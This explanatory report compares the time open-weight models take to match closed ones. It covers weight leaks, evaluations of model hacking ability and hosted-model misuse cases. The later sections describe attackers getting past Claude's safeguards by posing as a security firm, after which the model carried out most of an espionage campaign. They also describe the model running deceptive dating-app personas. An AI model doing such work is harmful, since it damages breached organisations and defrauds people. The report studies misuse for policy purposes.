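Google DeepMind gave academic researchers the AlphaFold 3 weights in November 2024, the same month that Boltz-1, the second copy of the model, appeared. Drug companies still needed one of the copies because DeepMind's terms excluded commercial use.

### Why GPT-3 took two years

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier for the think tank Rethink Priorities, traced the development of nine models similar to GPT-3 and drew on consultations with about 30 experts. The main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was the price of computing. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million, with a 90% confidence interval from $5 million to $33 million. Failed runs and preliminary experiments brought the total to about $49 million. Meta's copy, OPT-175B, cost about $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million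 altogether. Both of Meta's figures are far above the $50,000 that the Brown students' copy of GPT-2 cost.

The cost fell between 2020 and 2022 mainly because of better chips. The Nvidia A100, which Meta used, can be up to six times as efficient as the chip used to train GPT-3. Energy use, which can be compared without guessing at prices, also fell. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on another large open model, gives 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3 and 324 for OPT-175B, about a quarter as much. A team starting after March 2022 could have saved more, because DeepMind had by then published a better way to balance a model's size against the amount of training text. Cottier calculated that this method needed a third of the computation for the same performance.

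Engineering skill was the second obstacle. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the problems Meta's engineers faced while training the model on 992 A100s. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. At times the model's errors grew instead of shrinking, and the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with smaller adjustments to the weights. An inexperienced team could lose weeks of expensive computing before finding that remedy.

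Money can make up for some of the missing skill. Cottier estimates that a developer with $2 million for computing would have needed the talent and hardware of one of the top three to seven AI companies to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, which leaves room for failed runs and rented machines, about four people with two years' combined experience training large models would have been enough. Cottier warns that many of these estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten and rest on a few cases from one field. The order of the obstacles is probably more reliable than the amounts.

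OpenAI's paper made copying easier by giving the model's design and training settings. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, adopted the settings instead of searching for its own. Cottier estimated that this saved the group about a month, and that knowing all the settings saves a replicator about 8% of the computing. The lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by around two months and Meta by around two weeks. These periods are small shares of a 23-month interval. A developer that publishes its methods but withholds the weights therefore preserves most of the delay if training is expensive.

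Sponsors helped groups that could not have paid for the computing themselves. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free use of its machines, partly to test new hardware, and that French research agencies gave €3 million to train BLOOM. Even with free computing, EleutherAI's largest model had only 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

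Open tools also accumulated. In September 2019 Nvidia published Megatron-LM, the code behind its enlarged version of GPT-2. Meta later used an improved version for OPT-175B, and the BLOOM project used it too. Gokaslan told another researcher that a high-school student with this code and enough money could train a model like GPT-2. Cottier calls this a *diffusion cascade*, in which other developers publish tools, datasets and smaller models, and each publication removes part of the work of copying a model that is still private. OPT's training data, for instance, included OpenWebText2, a successor to the dataset the Brown students had built to copy GPT-2.

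The largest developers didn't need such help. DeepMind and Google already had the machines, data and engineers to build something like GPT-3, but mainly lacked the conviction that such a large model would be worth the expense. OpenAI's results gave them a reason to try. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought their work forward by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, recalled that colleagues had already started on larger models in late 2019 or soon after, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

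If this is right, OpenAI gave its best-funded competitors the most useful information when it described what GPT-3 could do. Keeping the weights private, even permanently, could not undo that. Withholding the paper as well would have delayed competitors for longer, and Cottier believes developers sometimes withheld papers on purpose. He estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back its own paper for about nine.

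### Copies that nobody could download

DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020, only seven months after OpenAI's announcement. DeepMind described Gopher publicly a year later but didn't release the weights. Before Meta published OPT-175B, companies had built nine models in GPT-3's class, including Google's PaLM and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo. None of the companies made the weights widely available.

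A competitor took seven months to build a model equal to GPT-3, but outside researchers waited 23 months for the weights of one. The seven-month figure matters to a government worried about what a foreign company can build. The 23-month figure is closer to M, the wait for a downloadable match. Much of the difference was due to commercial interest rather than technical difficulty, since a company that has spent millions on a model usually prefers to sell access to it.

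Such a delay can end abruptly because it lasts only until one capable company changes its mind. Meta's researchers wanted outsiders to be able to study large models, and according to Zhang and colleagues, restrictions on existing ones had hindered work on bias and other faults. Similarly, in 2019 more than five groups could have ended the delay on GPT-2 before two students did. Asking which groups had a reason to publish would have been a better way to forecast the date than counting those with the necessary skill.

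Meta let anyone download the versions of OPT with up to 66 billion weights, but it shared the full model only on request, with researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could have qualified. BLOOM, released the same year, had no such restriction and was similar to GPT-3. But in November 2022, Cottier was still 90% confident that no model was both clearly better than GPT-3 and immediately downloadable by anyone. By that stricter test, GPT-3 went unmatched for more than 29 months.

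Once somebody had published a model's weights, using them was cheap. Cottier calculated that running BLOOM for a day on rented machines would cost about $240 and produce 150 million English words, while the same quantity from GPT-3 through OpenAI's API would cost $4,000. The user needed some technical training, but far less expertise than the team that had built the model.

### When a match falls short

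OPT-175B is a match in the table because its average accuracy was close to GPT-3's. It did roughly as well on 10 of the 16 language tasks that Zhang and colleagues at Meta tried and worse on three. When the prompt included a few worked examples, its average fell behind GPT-3's. Some of the differences may come from the tests, because on one task the Meta team couldn't reproduce GPT-3's published score even when they ran GPT-3 through the API.

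How long GPT-4 went unmatched depends even more on the test. TIME reported that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to equal the original GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, also finds that matching GPT-4 took more than a year. But Cloutier and colleagues, who combined four older tests of knowledge, arithmetic and programming, conclude that the same Llama model closed the gap only with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that OpenAI released in the same month as GPT-4.

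OpenAI's lead with o1 lasted four months on the tests most favourable to DeepSeek, and about twice as long on others. DeepSeek-R1 arrived four months after o1-preview and caused technology shares to fall, as investors concluded that American companies had nearly lost their lead. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for reasoning models, R1 was still 12.1 points behind. An updated version closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. On the machine-learning tasks, too, the first R1 was a capable open reasoning model but had not quite caught up.

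Another example is DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024. Cloutier and colleagues put it almost level with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different combination of tests, pairs DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and gets a lag of 9.8 months.

Test scores can also consistently overstate a model's usefulness, because a developer can train the model on tasks that resemble a public test, which raises the score more than the usefulness. Businesses adopted later open models far more readily than R1, though Cloutier and colleagues surely exaggerate when they claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work despite its test results. If criminals find the same shortcomings as businesses, the danger spreads later than the date when an open model matches the withheld model's scores.

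For a particular danger, an average score could instead overstate the delay. It covers many abilities that a criminal doesn't need, and an open model that is a year behind in mathematics may already write convincing fraudulent emails. To judge harm, the useful comparison is between the withheld model and the open one on the dangerous task itself. None of the matches in the table rests on such a comparison except, in part, the one for GPT-2, whose language skills were close to the feared use.

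Differences in cost and disclosure help explain why the intervals varied. GPT-2 was cheap to copy, and OpenAI had described its method well. The developers of Stable Diffusion and the AlphaFold 3 copies also had published methods to work from, and their models were much smaller than the largest language models. GPT-4 was expensive, and OpenAI disclosed little about its design. OpenAI hid o1's method too, but competitors had a head start because by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering. More recent models have had shorter leads. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

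### Leaks and theft

A leak lets people use a model without paying to train it. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that Meta used 2,048 A100 chips for about five months to develop the models. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that computing would cost about $15 million. Some of the models were small enough to run on a single chip.

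Meta let the general public download Llama 2 in July 2023, so the leak of the first Llama brought unsupervised use forward by at most about five months. The Stable Diffusion leak mattered less because Stability AI already planned to publish the weights.

In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed another leak, in which an employee of a customer with early access had put one of the company's older models online. Mistral and Meta had both given copies to outsiders, and neither leak required anyone to break into a computer. Approved researchers received OPT-175B under a similar arrangement.

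Withheld weights can still be stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and describes a level of security to stop each. A company that can keep out ordinary criminals may still lose its weights to an intelligence service willing to spend years on the operation or to recruit an employee.

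Less skilled attackers may do more than states to end the delay for everyone. An amateur who obtains the weights might post them for attention, as people did with LLaMA, whereas a state that spent heavily to get them has strong reason to keep them to itself.

Simple methods can be enough to steal a model. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* mentions an exercise in which Microsoft's own security testers stole one using phishing, emails that trick people into giving away access, though the weights didn't spread. In a 2022 interview, the security specialist Nova DasSarma couldn't think of a real case of model theft but added that a victim might have kept it quiet. Cottier left leaks and espionage out of the study of GPT-3 because they didn't seem to have played a part.

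Information about a model can leak even if its weights stay private. A journalist appears to have described OpenAI's first DALL-E image generator, or an early version of it, 11 months before the company announced it. Cottier suspects that news also travels between researchers at competing companies. A competitor that hears early about a successful method can start on its copy before the public announcement, which makes the interval in the table shorter than the time the copy took.

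## How far behind are open-weight models now?

In 2026 the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones on most tests. Published estimates range from a few weeks to ten months, and much of the spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* put DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, 2.2 months behind. AISI put the same model five months behind on short hacking exercises. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests models for the US government, put it about eight months behind overall.

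### Measuring a lag

To measure a lag, an analyst fixes a level of ability, finds the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it, and subtracts their release dates. For example, AISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good at short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag was 131 days, or 4.3 months. In a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, so the lag there was 204 days, or 6.7 months.

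Two models seldom have exactly the same score, so the analyst also has to decide what counts as matching an earlier model. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, which is between the scores of GPT-5 (150, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). The lag is 8.4 months counting from GPT-5 and five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro. The actual lag is between those two figures, because Kimi K2.6 was better than GPT-5 but not as good as Gemini 3 Pro.

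To account for near-ties, Epoch recalculates every score many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. By this generous rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average would be six months.

Epoch and CAISI both use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In the version that CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes, the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

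1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise that chance to about 91%. The method can compare models that took different tests, but it assumes each model has a single level of ability. A model that is excellent at web pages and poor at exploits gets one score somewhere in between.

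Each of these lags is the age of the closed model that an open one has just equalled. A developer deciding whether to withhold a new model needs a forecast of how long open models will take to equal that model, which can be much longer. In July 2026 the commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about five months behind on Epoch's index, but projected that Chinese developers would need between eight and a half and 11 months to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, whose estimated score was well above Kimi K3's.

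### The estimates side by side

Epoch AI has measured the lag on its general index twice, first for January 2023 to October 2025 and then for the first five months of 2026. Ihle (2026) compared models on 17 tests and separated the tests with public questions from those with private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a specialised index for hacking from October 2026.

| Source and date | Test | Lag in months |
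|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3.5 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 |
| Ihle, May 2026 | Tests with public questions | 4–6 |
| Ihle, May 2026 | Tests with private questions | 8–10 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
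| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Epoch's general index, Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

CAISI named the closed models that GLM-5.2 equalled, and the months in its two July rows follow from their release dates.

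It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, and four to seven months for those it tested in 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* also finds a fall, from almost ten months in December 2024 to 3.4 for GLM-5.2. Epoch's general average rose slightly, but Epoch had changed its calculation, and the 90% interval around the earlier figure runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the rise may not reflect a real change. The lag also varies a lot from month to month. On Epoch's index, it disappeared in 2024 when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, then returned when OpenAI released o1-mini.

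The lag can also be expressed as a difference in the length of task a model can handle. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that used 291 hacking tasks and recorded how long each would take a person. The length of task the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were about 5.7 months behind. At any given date, then, an open model could complete hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

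### AISI's hacking tests

AISI's study is the most useful of these for judging harm because it measured a dangerous ability directly. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short tasks and long simulated attacks. It considered these two the most likely to be the leading open-weight models when they came out.

AISI tested the models on 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could compare the results with older ones. Each task covered a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen of the 70 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, and each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads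 and writes.

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and up to 50 million tokens per task, each open model was still comparable to the same closed models.

For the long attacks, AISI's main example is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't among the best at hacking.

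The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times on the simulated network for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help if the model occasionally succeeds, but not if it always stalls at the same step.

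AISI lists several limits. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had only a few networks, so it considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence than the four-month one. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep to a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. It ran them on other companies' machines, so real costs may differ from the advertised ones. The results apply only to hacking and don't predict when open models will reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

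### CAISI on GLM-5.2

CAISI independently reached a similar figure. It rated GLM-5.2 on par with Opus 4.6 in hacking ability and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability. The individual scores vary much more than these summaries suggest.

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
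| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing software | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench: building exploits | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 did about as well on the science questions as Opus 4.8, a closed model less than three weeks older. On PortBench, a private benchmark written by CAISI, it was far behind Opus 4.8 and significantly worse than even Opus 4.6. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

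CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what they could do. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so a criminal with a public account may have less of an advantage over one using GLM-5.2 than the table shows. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits step by step, although it did refuse most openly malicious requests.

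### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and some commentators concluded that the lag was over. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which produces the part of a website that visitors see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

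Moonshot's results offered some support for this. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, and Fable 5, then five weeks old, on 12. But as scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the tests measured either vision or work as an agent, and none measured hacking, biology or chemistry.

A week after the announcement, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint test of the model's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, slightly more than in CAISI's earlier test. The most serious outcome is *arbitrary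 code execution*, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

The institutes didn't convert these results into months, and their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 is imprecise because it rests on ExploitBench alone. But a model can be well behind the best closed models and still be dangerous to victims with weak defences. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten runs, and the institutes concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it a way in. Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

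Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial phase. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives it a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming through the command line, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The company offered hosted access on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face.

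Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore level with leading closed models on at least one coding test, but it may compare quite differently in hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot said it had cut data about hacking from the model before releasing the weights. If the cut worked, the lag is longer in hacking than in coding because of Moonshot's choice, and another developer could choose differently.

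### Why the estimates differ

Public test scores may overstate the abilities of open-weight models more than those of closed ones. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, agrees that the leading Chinese developers pay slightly more attention to benchmarks, because they want to be seen as close behind American developers. But he calls it "incredibly naive" to attribute their results to this alone, and considers the models strong.

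Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. It still found the large gap on PortBench, so poor hosting can't fully explain it.

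Easy tests hide differences between models. Every model in CAISI's comparison scored at least 97% on one set of school-level mathematics problems, so their scores could differ by at most three percentage points. Small choices by the tester also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had recommended.

Long tasks have the opposite effect, because small weaknesses accumulate. Suppose for simplicity that the 32 steps of The Last Ones are equally hard and independent. A model that succeeds at each step 93% of the time completes the whole attack about once in ten runs, as Kimi K3 did. At 99% per step, it completes about seven in ten, as the best closed model did. A gap of six percentage points per step therefore becomes a gap of about sixty points over the whole attack. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open models can look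 strong but lack some of the "generalization magic juice" of closed ones. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, but AISI's results on long attacks are consistent with this suggestion.

For the same reason, the measured gap depends on how an index weights its tests. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, on which Kimi K3 was less than two months behind. The same model was about five months behind on Epoch's index, which accounts for the difficulty of each test. In September 2026 Epoch tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a task developers have less reason to train for, and found open-weight models about seven months behind.

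The true lag is longer than any of these figures because they leave out unreleased models. Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, and closed developers sometimes keep their best model to themselves for safety or commercial reasons. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and some of those weeks belong in the lag. Dating an open model from its announcement can also understate the lag, because the weights may come out later. Moonshot released the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro about two weeks after its hosted service.

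AISI, CAISI, Lyptus Research and Epoch all estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, a narrower spread than the full range of estimates. Evidence from private tests and long attacks favours the upper half of the four-to-seven-month range. None of the groups in the table measured help with biological weapons, so applying the same lag to biology would be a guess.

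### From the data centre to the home computer

The first open-weight model to match a closed one usually needs data-centre hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only some of the weights for each piece of text. It uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time, which reduces computation, but the machine still has to store them all, and a good home graphics card can hold only roughly a fiftieth of them. People with ordinary computers have to wait until somebody trains a much smaller model that performs as well.

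Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best AI performance within a year or less. If that still holds, someone with a home computer waits perhaps five to eight months longer than someone who can rent a cluster. The extra wait matters most for opportunists, who won't spend much on an attack. It also matters for supervision, because a company that rents out chips can close a customer's account, but nobody oversees what people run on their own computers. An organised criminal group can afford to rent a cluster, so its delay ends when a large open-weight model comes out.

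### What keeps the lag short

Followers need less computing than leaders did. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 in January 2026. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150, and Epoch estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, about 11 times as many. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot used much less computing to reach almost the same score. This is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues described, and it works faster when leaders have already shown which methods are worth trying.

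Developers also buy similar training material. Much recent progress comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks that a program can mark and learns from the successful attempts. Lambert reports that the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new sets of these tasks, and that followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. He expects open models to have more trouble keeping up as the important tasks move from programming, where much code is public, to fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the data is private.

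Distillation is the most disputed explanation. A follower can train its model on a stronger model's answers, or have the stronger model grade its model's attempts. Either way, it pays for API access instead of costly human experts and experiments. But it still needs enough chips to train its own model, and it gets nothing useful to copy when the stronger model refuses to answer.

Anthropic has reported several times that it traced distillation campaigns to Chinese developers, as scaling01 notes. In June 2026 the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. The release dates make distillation from Opus 4.8 less likely. Anthropic released it only 19 days before GLM-5.2 came out, which left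 time for some late adjustments but hardly for building a model on its answers. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for almost eight weeks by then.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits than at other work. Closed models' safeguards may have blocked most requests for exploits, leaving few examples to learn from. If so, refusals protect against copying as well as direct misuse. But training mainly on web design and office work would produce the same pattern of scores.

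Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months distillation saves. Since about autumn 2025, Chinese models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American models' scores, even though Chinese developers have less computing power. Large-scale distillation would produce this pattern, but scaling01 acknowledges that it could also occur if catching up is easier than leading, or if developers are training for the index. Amodei, who is well informed but an interested party, claims that distillation brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier. Lambert thinks people who treat distillation as the main cause overlook the importance of practice tasks.

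The disagreement affects how much a developer gains by restricting access, because distillation depends on hosted access. Suppose selling a model to the public shortens the delay from seven months to five. In the invented example, each month of delay averted 60 incidents, so keeping the model off the market would avert another 120. The developer would have to weigh that against everything the public gains from using the model. If Lambert is right and followers rely mainly on practice tasks that they can buy elsewhere, closing the hosted service would hardly lengthen the delay.

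## How much misuse goes through hosted access?

Criminals, propagandists and state agencies all use hosted models, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent misuse. Nobody knows how much of it there is. Most of the published cases come from AI companies that investigated their own users and chose which findings to describe. These cases set a lower limit on C, the monthly harm under controlled access in the formula for harm averted. They also give some idea of what a company can stop when the model runs on its own servers.

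### Extortion and espionage in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from organisations and demand money. Claude Code is an *agent*, meaning the model runs commands itself and uses the results to decide what to do next. According to The Japan Times (2025), the campaign hit at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, health care providers and emergency services. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts after the criminal had already taken the data.

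Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed in November and attributed this campaign to a group working for the Chinese state. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. It told Claude that it was a security company testing its clients' defences, and Claude then did 80–90% of the work without human help. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days tracing it and closing accounts, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded.

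These cases support both sides of the debate. The attackers got past the safeguards on a hosted model, even though Anthropic puts unusual effort into them. But Anthropic could reconstruct the attacks from its own records, tell the victims and shut the accounts. If the group had run an equally capable model on its own machines, the victims might still have discovered the intrusions, but they would have had no easy way to learn that an AI had carried them out.

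### A year of banned accounts

Single cases reveal little about how much misuse occurs. The nearest thing to a count is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity against ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Two-thirds of the accounts (560) were used to work on malicious software, while only 54 were used to move between machines inside a network the user had broken into. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for who the user appeared to be, how much Claude had contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

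That rise may partly reflect better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The score also doesn't measure harm. It adds the components instead of multiplying them, so someone who builds working malware and never uses it can still score highly. The espionage group got the maximum of 100, although it used only 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had set Claude up to carry out one stage of an attack after another.

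The 832 accounts average about 70 a month, for one company and one kind of misuse. The true number of malicious accounts is higher, because the analysis covers only those with enough detail to classify, and nobody can count the ones Anthropic missed. There could be fewer people than accounts, since one person can run many. In a separate case, a single propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

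### Break-ins in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

| Case | Scale | Time reported | What Anthropic stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage, mainly against Ukraine and Europe | More than 20 organisations targeted; mail taken from at least eight | – | Further use of Claude, after the thefts |
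| Chinese-speaking group, including two students | About 50 organisations targeted | – | Further use of Claude, after several thefts |
| French-speaking political hacker | 42 targets, access to at least 14 | One month | Further use of Claude, after the thefts |
| Suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Data of about 200 organisations taken through one software supplier, and of thousands through another | Three weeks of attacks on one stolen account key | Further use of Claude, after the thefts |
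| Dating apps with undisclosed AI personas | At least 25,000 people deceived | Two weeks observed | The accounts behind the personas |
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | About 70 sites and 8,913 articles | Sites set up in mid-2025, detected that September | The operation, before it found a real audience |

Companies seldom publish both when misuse began and when they noticed it, so an average time to detection isn't available. The periods in the table run from weeks to a few months, which is slow compared with the attacks. One suspected ShinyHunters member went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban days later limits the number of victims, but only a filter that blocks the request as it arrives can protect the first victim.

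A provider has more time to act against propaganda. The advertising agency needed months to build its sites and attract readers, and Anthropic could see the articles as Claude wrote them. In Anthropic's experience, most such operations drew little or no genuine attention, and it shut down several before they had an audience. The exceptions involved people who already worked for an established outlet, such as Russian state media.

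The safeguards barely worked in the dating-app case. A Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Customers believed they were talking to real people and paid to continue. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. Investigators could recognise the fraud only by looking at the accounts together, which requires central logs that nobody keeps for downloaded models.

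None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which the company attributes to their stricter safeguards. That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence because Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months when the period ended, and only approved organisations could use Mythos Preview. Criminals may also have seen no reason to switch, since they could already rob thousands of organisations with the older models.

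At least one of the Russian operation's methods has outside confirmation. In July 2026, Microsoft analysts published an account of how attackers were using hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware, and Anthropic recognised the same method in its records. For most of the other cases, the only public evidence is the provider's own account.

### Fraud and propaganda on ChatGPT

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That is about two a month. A "network" can be one person with a few accounts or an office full of staff, so the total is a poor measure of the number of victims.

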